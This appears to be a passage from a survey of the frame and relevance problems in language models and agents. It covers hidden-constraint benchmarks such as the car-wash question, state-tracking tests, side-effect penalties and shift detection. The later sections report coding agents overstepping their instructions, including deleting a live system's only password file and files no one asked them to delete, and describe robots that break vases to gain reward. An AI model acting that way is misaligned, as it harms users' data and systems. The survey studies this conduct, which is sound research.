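So large models have this kind of background knowledge. But FrameBench makes that knowledge easy to use, because each question mentions the relevant topic. A model asked whether Noah quit his job doesn't have to work out that his job matters.

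Oka's test, in which a model guides someone to a library, makes the task easy in the same way, because the prompt explicitly asks which of the ten events in the city affect the route and which can be ignored. In a second question, the path near a café is closed and the trip includes a train journey to a museum, so the delays at the station now matter. Oka gave the test five times to each of 13 models that were widely available in 2025. Models earn up to ten points for each of six qualities, including selecting relevant information, adapting to new information and explaining their decisions clearly.

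This test largely measures how well a model can talk about relevance when someone raises the subject. Dennett's robots had to act on the relevant facts without being given a list of ten candidates. A harder test would ask the model only for directions and check whether its route avoided the apartment building that might collapse.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

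The car's need to be there is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides which answer is right. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so distance works as a shortcut, much as grass did for the cow classifier. A planning program such as STRIPS would get the question right if its designer had made the car's presence a precondition for washing it. Nobody writes that precondition for a language model, so the model has to supply it itself.

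The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 of them recommended walking on a single try, and only five answered correctly in all ten repeats. Opper is a vendor and published the test on its own blog four days after the original post, so the result deserves less weight than a careful study. But the test is easy to repeat, and later studies also found that many models recommend walking.

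One objection is that the question is ambiguous, because the car's location isn't given and a sensible person might walk over first to check for a queue. This objection may have some merit. Li and colleagues later built a test from scenarios on which human raters agreed. A car-wash scenario was among the candidates that failed, even after a rewrite, but they don't report why.

Still, ambiguity doesn't explain the reasons in models' answers. Jo (2026) sorted one model's wrong answers in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* and found that about 70% considered only distance, for example, that 100 metres takes a minute or two to walk. Another 20% or so added that walking saves fuel or is better for the environment. These reasons would make sense for someone going to the car wash without a car.

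### Making a model state the task

Jo wanted to know what kind of help would correct the answer. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres, with 20 trials for each version of the prompt:

| What the model received besides the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user and her car | 6 |
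| The role, and an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these, and more background about the trip | 20 |

The facts included the locations of the user (at home) and her car (in the driveway). This removed the ambiguity about where the car was, but the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. The instruction to state the task worked much better, producing 17 correct answers out of 20, although it added no information about the car. All 17 described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while the three wrong answers described it in terms of the person. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

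The model evidently had the background knowledge of how car washes work. When it gave a wrong answer to the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question, but it could only help a model that already had that knowledge. One wrong answer even included the statement "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

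The expert role seems to have included an instruction to "consider all relevant factors", but this made no difference, as one would expect from the relevance problem.

With only 20 trials, these percentages are imprecise. Six correct answers out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 54%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one between six and 17, but this result comes from one question and one model.

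The improvement was also fragile. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt that asks for the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same instruction inside the 60-plus-line prompt of a real interview-coaching product. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

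Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one informal test, the model first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be there, and finally told the user to drive. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer's order from that of the rest of the long prompt, which also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so its perfect score may be due more to the model being newer than to the short prompt.

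### The same errand at every distance

Li and colleagues examined how much the answer depends on distance. They used seven models that anyone can download and three errands for which one needs the car: washing it, filling it with petrol and having a tyre replaced. The models didn't write anything. Instead, the researchers measured how probable each model found the two possible answers, and calculated a score:

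s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. A score of 2.2, the average for Qwen3.5-27B on the car wash, makes walking about nine times as probable as driving. The small Qwen3-4B averaged 13.8, which makes walking nearly a million times as probable. Six of the seven models gave walking to the car wash the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, gave driving the higher probability in all six.

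The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. In every model, both scores fell together as the distance grew. If a model had understood that the car must be at the car wash, its car-wash score would have stayed negative at every distance, while its coffee score would have started high and fallen. The correlation between the errand score and the coffee score was at least 0.80 for all 21 combinations of model and errand, and above 0.9 for most.

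The errand did make some difference. The table gives the shortest distance at which four of the models preferred to drive:

| Model | To the car wash | To the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

These models treat the need for the car as one factor to weigh against a short distance, when it should decide the answer by itself. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which answers correctly, does this. Its preference for driving grows with distance much as it does when the trip is for coffee, although washing the car requires bringing it at any distance.

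An earlier version of the paper emphasized its estimate that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The revised version treats this only as a rough ranking, because the ratio depends on how one removes the distance or the goal from the question. For Qwen3.5-27B, the ratio is 9.2 with one method and 1.2 with another.

Two important limits of the experiment are that most of the models are small and that all of them had to answer at once, without first working through the problem in writing. Models also don't always take the shortcut. Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't do the job, and at every price five of six models chose the business that could.

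### More questions of the same kind

The car wash question might be an unusual case. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. One category covers physical constraints like the one in the car wash question. For example, you have to return a rental car to an agency across the street, or take a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. In another category, something is broken. For example, if your internet connection is down, should you google the problem or call your provider?

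Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o, a much older model, got 39.7%. The models averaged 40.0% on physical constraints, one of the two hardest categories. That average includes zeros from GPT-4o and its smaller version. The other six models averaged about 53%, and the best of them scored 73%.

Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, improved overall scores by only about three points. On physical constraints it appeared to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Claude Opus 4.6, but the sample is too small for these results to be reliable. Each category has five questions, and although Tang reports running each question ten times, the published totals of 300 answers per model imply only three runs. If there were three, Claude's score fell by one answer out of 15.

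A more serious weakness is that no people took the test. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for humans, but every model got three of them wrong on every attempt. Without human answers, readers cannot tell whether the models share a blind spot or those three questions are flawed.

BrainBench suggests that models fall for more than one trick question. But a model could do well on the walk-or-drive questions by always choosing the vehicle, without understanding anything about cars or boats. The original car-wash question has the same flaw.

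### Taking the constraint away

One can rule this out by asking a second question in which the constraint doesn't apply. For instance, someone going to the car wash to pick up a gift card should walk. This is Dennett's test of whether an agent would have acted differently in different circumstances. A model that recommends driving in both cases fails the test, even though it answers the viral question correctly.

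Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs, and tested ten models on it in July 2026. Each scenario has an "Active" version, in which the hidden constraint applies, and a "Removed" version, in which it doesn't. The two versions differ in a single fact, and their lengths differ by at most two words. Human raters chose the best action in each version. A scenario qualified only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the best action in each version and that action changed between versions. Each model then chose between the same two actions seven times for each version.

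The researchers measure what they call selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is removed. A model that always chooses driving has p_A = p_R = 1, and one that always chooses walking has p_A = p_R = 0, so both have a selectivity of 0. A model that chooses driving only when the task requires the car has a selectivity of 1.

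For example, GPT-5.4 was right 91.6% of the time in the Active version, so p_A is 0.916. In the Removed version it was right 69.4% of the time and chose the action that was no longer necessary the other 30.6%, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610.

The last two columns of the table count scenarios, based on the model's most common answer to each version. A model over-applies a constraint if it acts on the constraint in both versions, and misses the constraint if it acts on it in neither.

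| | p_A | p_R | S | Over-applied | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – |

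On an ordinary test with only Active questions, Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first with a perfect score. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it took the unnecessary action in 18% of its answers to the Removed questions. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

The human figures come from the same raters whose agreement decided which scenarios to keep. A scenario was kept only if at least four in five raters agreed, so human selectivity could not be lower than 0.6. A new group of people would probably score below 0.867, so the best models may already be about as selective as people, at least on everyday questions with two listed options.

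### Over-applied and missed constraints

The models over-applied a constraint much more often than they missed one. Across 1,000 combinations of model and scenario, the ten models chose the right action in both versions in 720, over-applied the constraint in 216 and missed it in 62.

Walking to get a car washed wastes the whole trip, while driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes only a little petrol, so an adviser who isn't sure might reasonably lean towards taking the car. But a model that understands why a car wash requires the car has no reason to be unsure when the errand is a gift card. Advising someone to drive for the gift card is therefore evidence that the model hasn't understood, even where the advice does little practical harm.

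The car-wash question's fame may also partly explain this. Models trained after February 2026 may have learned that a question of this form has a surprising answer. Li and colleagues note that this could raise scores on the Active questions, and that their paired scoring partly corrects for it. A model that has only learned to expect a trick will tend to get the Removed question wrong.

Most of the constraints the models missed were of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. Models chose the right action in 73% of these Active questions, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types, such as being unable to carry a sofa on foot or finding that a shop has closed. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. There are only 16 scenarios of this type, but the differences between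 models are large. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed Jo's bare question 20 times out of 20 but was right on 69% of these scenarios. So the famous question seems harder than most of its kind, and a model's answer to it is a poor measure of the model's general ability.

Li and colleagues also tried stating the constraint in an extra clause, which raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the Active questions from 80% to 97%. An extra clause of similar length that didn't state the constraint had almost no effect. Models that had already missed few constraints gained little. This agrees with Jo's result from asking the leading question. The models that miss a constraint can nearly always use it once somebody mentions it, so their difficulty is in bringing it up unprompted, which is the relevance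 problem.

### Do better instructions help?

Li and colleagues tested a simple remedy that Jo's results suggest, which is to tell the model to think about what the task requires. They tried three such instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal depends on, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction improved selectivity after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

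Listing the necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its performance on the Active questions was already close to its limit and stayed there, but it over-applied constraints about five percentage points more often, possibly because having to list conditions led it to come up with some that didn't apply.

A fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable, did more damage. DeepSeek R1 then over-applied constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the Active questions barely changed, so a test without the Removed questions would not have revealed the harm.

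This is consistent with Jo's result. Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't one of the four models Li and colleagues used here, always missed the constraint in the bare car-wash question, so it had plenty of room to improve. But Jo asked only the version in which driving is right. Nobody has shown that the model, given the same instruction, would still recommend walking to someone who wanted a gift card.

On an older benchmark by the same group, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where a constraint applied, the questions the instruction was meant to help with. The whole improvement came from questions without a constraint, so the overall average was misleading. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question. The pairs in the older benchmark differ in many more words than those in CORE-100, but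 Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the two benchmarks explains the conflicting results. They also tried only one wording of each instruction, so a better one may exist.

Models that grade other models' answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a set of answers using notes that described the hidden constraint in each scenario. It graded every Active answer correctly. For the Removed questions, the notes still described the constraint even though it no longer applied, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the notes contained only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes on the same set.

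## Do AI agents track what their actions change?

AI agents usually get the direct effects of an action right but miss many indirect ones. An agent that predicted every effect correctly could still do damage, because users usually say what they want changed but not what should stay the same. In one set of tests from 2026, coding agents overstepped their instructions in 0.2% to 28% of tasks, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

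### The spoon in the cup

When a robot moves a cup, the spoon in the cup moves too. Accounting for indirect effects like this one is called the ramification problem. A designer can state a general rule, such as "anything in a container is wherever the container is", and let the program work out what else moves. This is easier than adding the spoon to the description of moving a cup, because the next cup might hold a teabag instead.

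The rule about containers conflicts with the law of inertia. The spoon is still in the cupboard according to inertia but on the table according to the container rule, so the program needs a way to determine which rule takes precedence. Successor state axioms avoid the conflict, but only because the designer has already worked out the indirect effects by hand. Indirect effects can also form chains. In a world of blocks, lifting one block leaves the block below it clear, and if a block counts as "stable" when it is clear and on the table, the block below may now be stable too.

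### Nineteen actions later

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, tested language models on eight puzzle worlds from a planning competition, with blocks to stack, trucks to drive and so on. The model reads the rules, the starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions, and then answers a question about the result. Some questions are true or false. Others ask for a full answer, such as every property of a certain ball. The table gives the percentage of full answers that were right:

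| | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 60.3 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o, properties of one object | 88.5 | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all questions | 46.0 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | 21.7 | 17.0 | 11.7 |

GPT-4o's average score doesn't reflect most of its decline, because the average includes questions about only the last action, which sequence length hardly affects, and counting questions, on which GPT-4o scored about 10% from the start.

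As the action sequences grew longer, the models remained fairly good at direct effects but got worse at indirect effects and at facts that no action could change, such as which locations are connected. The last result is odd, because getting those facts right requires only the law of inertia. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlook such facts in a long text because none of the actions mentions them.

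The researchers then added rules about indirect effects to the puzzles. GPT-4o got none of the full answers right, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4%. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview's score was seven out of 38, so the sample is too small for the percentage to be precise. GPT-4o's answers often left out the indirect effects altogether, although the puzzles included the rules for them. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the original puzzles, which didn't contain those rules.

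### One error of each kind

*ProRAC*, by Haoyong Wu and Yongmei Liu, sorts models' mistakes on puzzles like these under the three classical problems.

If a truck drives from one depot to another, a crate on a pallet somewhere else should stay on its pallet. Models sometimes change the state of unrelated objects like the crate, and Wu and Liu count this error under the frame problem. They also include cases where a model fails to update an object that the action did affect, although this is the opposite error.

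As an example of the ramification problem, suppose block A is on block B and someone moves A to the table. Models record that A is now on the table with nothing on top of it, but miss that B now has nothing on top of it either.

In the third kind of error, the model adds a condition of its own and so rejects an action that the rules allow. For example, it might require fuel for a truck in a puzzle where trucks don't use any. Wu and Liu relate this to the qualification problem, but it is nearly the reverse of what worried McCarthy. A puzzle's rules do list every condition, so the model should treat them as complete rather than add to them, as McCarthy's dunce did with his sea monster.

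*ProRAC* tracks changes by calling the language model once for each action, giving it the current state, and having it write out the complete next state. This often improved accuracy a lot. On true-or-false questions about the effects of actions in one puzzle world, DeepSeek-V3 went from 52% to 100%. But in a world with a long list of connections between locations, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole state fell from 80% to 53%. STRIPS also carried the old description forward, but it copied the unchanged facts mechanically, whereas a language model has to rewrite them each time and can leave some out.

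Wu and Liu also found wrong labels in the 2024 benchmark and suspect that some remain uncorrected, which is another reason to treat its scores as approximate.

### Models of 2026

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking. Each model received the complete state of a small software system, a command, and the code the command runs. It had to list everything the command would change, and its answer counted as right only if the whole resulting state was right.

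When the command changed nothing, the models were right 99–100% of the time. When it changed something, they were right 10–23% of the time:

| Changes to predict | Lowest and highest score among the seven models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive commands, such as one that blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar.

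The near-perfect score when nothing changes is less impressive because of the answer format. The models list only what changes, and everything else is assumed to stay the same, as in STRIPS. An empty list is therefore correct whenever nothing changes, and several models also gave empty lists when a great deal should have changed.

The low scores are also partly unfair, because some commands record the exact time at which they run, which no model could know in advance. Such values were involved in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures need another explanation. A common one is that the model omitted a secondary effect. For example, returning a piece of equipment updates the item's record and also creates a new log entry. In failures where the command should have created something new, the models left it out 68–79% of the time. This differs a little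 from the spoon example, because the code states the log entry explicitly and the model only has to follow it.

These mistakes could be hard to spot. Four of the seven models correctly predicted the command's return message in at least half of their failures with three or more changes. Someone who saw only the message would have no reason to suspect that the model had the state wrong.

Liu and colleagues supply the correct state before every command, so their test doesn't show whether models can keep track of the state over a long sequence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts this ability into four levels. At the first, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, new values can replace old ones. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when someone flips a switch. The fourth includes harder cases, such as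 following five cups while someone keeps shuffling them. None of the existing models tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level.

Writing out their reasoning before acting seems to help models track changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B had to act on files after a change in which ones were locked. When it acted immediately, it moved the newly locked file in 17 cases and the newly unlocked one in only four, as if nothing had changed since the opening description. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it moved the locked file in four cases and the unlocked one in 37. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on computer code also improves this kind of tracking.

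### What a goal leaves out

Even an agent that can predict what its actions will change may have no reason to avoid causing damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could damage too many other things, such as the walls and the electrical sockets, for the designer to add a penalty for each.

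"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a goal that mentions only one aspect of the world may implicitly treat all the others as unimportant. An agent pursuing that goal might then do major damage for even a tiny advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 1 point for delivering a box and loses 0.01 for every second it takes. The direct route takes 10 seconds and earns 0.90, but the robot breaks a vase on the way. Going around the vase takes 12 seconds and earns 0.88. The robot takes the direct route to gain 0.02, because its score doesn't count the broken vase.

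According to a footnote in the paper, this seems related to the frame problem. Both involve accounting for an enormous number of things that an action should leave alone, without listing them. But the logical frame problem is about stating that these things do stay the same, rather than that they should. A robot with a perfect solution to the frame problem would correctly predict that its action will break the vase, but it could still take that action.

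Missing knowledge can also cause side effects. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out that any model of a complex environment leaves something out. Better prediction would have saved Dennett's first robot from the bomb, but it wouldn't stop a robot from breaking a vase if its objective gave it no reason to avoid doing so.

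### Reading preferences from the room

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that an agent could learn what people care about from the present state of the world, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have presumably been walking around it, so a robot can infer without being told that it should too.

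The weakness of this idea is that the present state also contains things nobody wants. A room may have dust on the shelves and a vase on the floor, and a cleaning robot that took both as evidence of what people like would be useless. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) therefore treat "don't change much" as only a coarse approximation to what people want.

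### Penalties for side effects

A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. Most proposals fit one formula:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and λ sets how much that distance matters.

If the moved box and the broken vase in the box example each count as one unit of change, and the penalty is applied once at the end, going through the vase now earns 0.90 − 2λ, going around it earns 0.88 − λ, and doing nothing earns 0. If λ is below 0.02, the robot still breaks the vase. If λ is above 0.88, it never moves the box. Between those limits, it moves the box without breaking the vase, as the designer wanted, but in a real environment the designer doesn't know the limits.

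Choosing the baseline is also hard. Amodei and colleagues argue that if the baseline is the starting state, the robot will resist changes that other people make. If someone takes the vase away to wash it, the robot may try to put it back.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. But suppose the robot's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The robot takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward. Because the vase would have smashed without the robot, the robot then puts it back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline.

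A third version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. However, this also removes the incentive to undo changes that should be undone. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, when the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. Doing nothing is also an unsafe baseline for a robot driving on a motorway.

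Researchers have also tried different measures of distance. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states unreachable, so smashing a vase is penalised more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes to how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Lindner and colleagues object that the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is bad, so the designer still has to supply some notion of value. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is unchanging if it is described as "on", but constantly changing if it is described by the position of its blades. Fodor made much the same complaint about the law of inertia.

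Much of this work used small artificial worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), for instance, includes a test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a careless agent can push a box into a spot from which it can't be retrieved.

### Unrequested changes by coding agents

Coding agents work in real file systems, usually with brief instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless tasks that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

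The table shows how often an agent did something out of scope, for the three models that the researchers ran in all four products:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues, whereas they ran the other products with fewer checks. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so the caution doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The overstepping rates may all be somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged turned out to be fine, all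 of them in one type of scenario.

The researchers also tried stating in the prompt what the agent was allowed to touch. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, and overstepped 17.1% of the time when it didn't. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it. Similarly, in the results on hidden constraints, models could usually respect a condition once somebody mentioned it. But in the larger and more varied set of scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Whoever writes the statement also has to know what needs protecting, so this approach is less likely to help a user who has forgotten that the passwords are in that folder.

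In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on routine programming jobs, mostly with models from 2025. One job was to move a function from one file to another. This has ramifications, because every other file that uses the function has to be updated to look for it in the new place. In file-management jobs, smolagents and OpenHands deleted files they hadn't been asked to delete in 8–24% of cases, depending on the model. When the job was only to write code, this happened in at most 0.5% of cases. Some of the file jobs required the agent to find and delete a misplaced file, so picking the wrong file probably accounts for part of the difference.

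Do and colleagues found that agents altered the user's input in 50.5% of cases. This is less alarming in the code-writing jobs, where the input altered was the written description above a function, though the agent should have left it alone. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 2.2% of cases. Adding guidelines and special-purpose tools reduced misbehaviour of all kinds by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. They argue that the agents didn't lack knowledge and that better prompts alone would not have been enough.

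Harm may be easier to miss when an agent completes its task than when it fails. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) therefore counts cases where an agent passes the ordinary test for its task but also does harm, like the robot that delivers the box but breaks the vase.

Whoever writes such a test has to decide beforehand what counts as harm, so specifying the test raises the same difficulty as specifying the goal. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where someone can list the boundaries before the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes this problem for agents that use websites. Such an agent may add an item the user never asked for to a shopping basket. A scoring guide can't list every way a task might go wrong, so the paper recommends a separate check, after the agent has finished, of everything it did.

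## Can a system notice that an assumption has failed?

A system can often detect that something is wrong without a list of everything that might go wrong. Engineers score how unusual an input is, compare recent data with the training data, or watch the system's confidence, and each method relies on its own assumption. It is harder to tell which anomalies matter, because most are harmless. Another problem is that language models often detect that a question lacks a premise but answer it anyway.

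### Scoring how unusual an input is

To score inputs, engineers choose some features to measure, or take them from a trained network. They calculate each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training data. The score of a new input x is then:

u(x) = Σⱼ ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

For example, a feature that is two standard deviations from its mean adds 4 to the score. Engineers pick a threshold that few ordinary inputs exceed, and the system raises an alarm for any input that scores above it.

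This works only if inputs that break the system's assumptions have unusual features, and a cow on a beach may not. In the earlier pictures of cows and camels, the features could be the animal (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) and the ground (1 for grass, 0 for sand). Both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every picture scores exactly 2, including a cow on sand. A more elaborate score, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how features vary together. It gives a cow on sand 20 and a cow on grass about 1, but somebody still has to measure both the animal and the ground.

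### Comparing recent data with old

One unusual input may be a fluke, so engineers also compare whole batches of data. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, F(t) is the share of the training data at or below some value t, and G(t) is the same share for recent data. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

Suppose a hospital compares the temperatures of recent patients with those of the patients in its training data. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, D, is at 38 °C, which 20% of the training patients and 30% of the recent patients exceeded, so D is 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance would produce a gap above about 0.06 only one time in 20, so the hospital should conclude that its patients have changed. With 100 in each group, the threshold is about 0.19, and the test would miss the same change.

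The comparison works only if the change appears in the data being compared. A concept shift, such as a stricter definition of high blood pressure, leaves the readings unchanged, so the comparison would miss it.

Machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to detect shifts in the input data. The best approach used a previously trained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then tested those numbers for a shift.

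### Watching confidence

A classifier usually gives each label y a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the highest of these:

c(x) = max over y of exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

If "camel" scores 3 and "cow" scores 0, the system's confidence in "camel" is about 0.95. Engineers can program the system to request help whenever its confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.8.

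This relies on confidence falling when mistakes become more likely. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. The classifier that used only the background could be perfectly calibrated on its training data. If the animals then swap surroundings, the classifier will still be 95% confident, because the sand is just as easy to recognize, but it will be right only 5% of the time.

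*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well models' uncertainty estimates hold up when data shift away from the training data. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, and adjusting a model's confidence beforehand on unshifted data didn't prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped most. Two years later, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that newer image models were better calibrated and lost less of their calibration under shift. In language models, the later stages of training can worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, but less closely afterwards.

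### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, and one in 1,000 breaks an assumption. A monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others:

- Of the 1,000 inputs that break the assumption, it catches 950.
- Of the 999,000 that don't, it flags 49,950.

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, or about 2%. Catching all 1,000 real cases would barely raise that share, because the false alarms come from a much larger group. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

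Alarms are more reliable when many failures happen at once. If a power cut causes half of all inputs to break the assumption, 95% of the alarms are real. The proportion of inputs that set off an alarm also rises, from about 5% to 50%, so it makes sense to monitor that proportion as well as individual alarms.

### Which differences matter?

An alarm can also correctly detect a shift that doesn't matter. Hospitals buy new thermometers, phones get better cameras, and summer photographs are greener than winter ones, but a model may be just as accurate after these changes. Larger samples make such alarms more common. With a million patients in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would raise an alarm over a gap of a fifth of a percentage point.

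This brings back the relevance problem in a milder form. If a monitor reports every difference, someone has to go through the list, as Dennett's robot R2D1 went through its implications. But engineers can often measure the harm directly by checking the model's answers against the right ones for a sample of recent cases, which requires no theory of which differences matter. Rabanser and colleagues also found that a classifier trained to tell old data from new helped show what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

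However, the right answers may arrive late or never. Engineers then have to decide in advance what to measure, which is a judgement about relevance. They make it only once and without the time pressure that the robot faced with the bomb, but they can still leave something out. A monitor on the camera images of Waymo's cars could have detected the dark traffic lights, which the cars handled, but not the shortage of staff to answer the cars' requests.

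### What theory says about unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in some settings, no learning algorithm can produce a good detector for every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. They used the standard theory of learnability, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably get close to the best possible result. Part of the difficulty is that the detector has to learn without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, and some unfamiliar sources produce inputs that look just like familiar ones.

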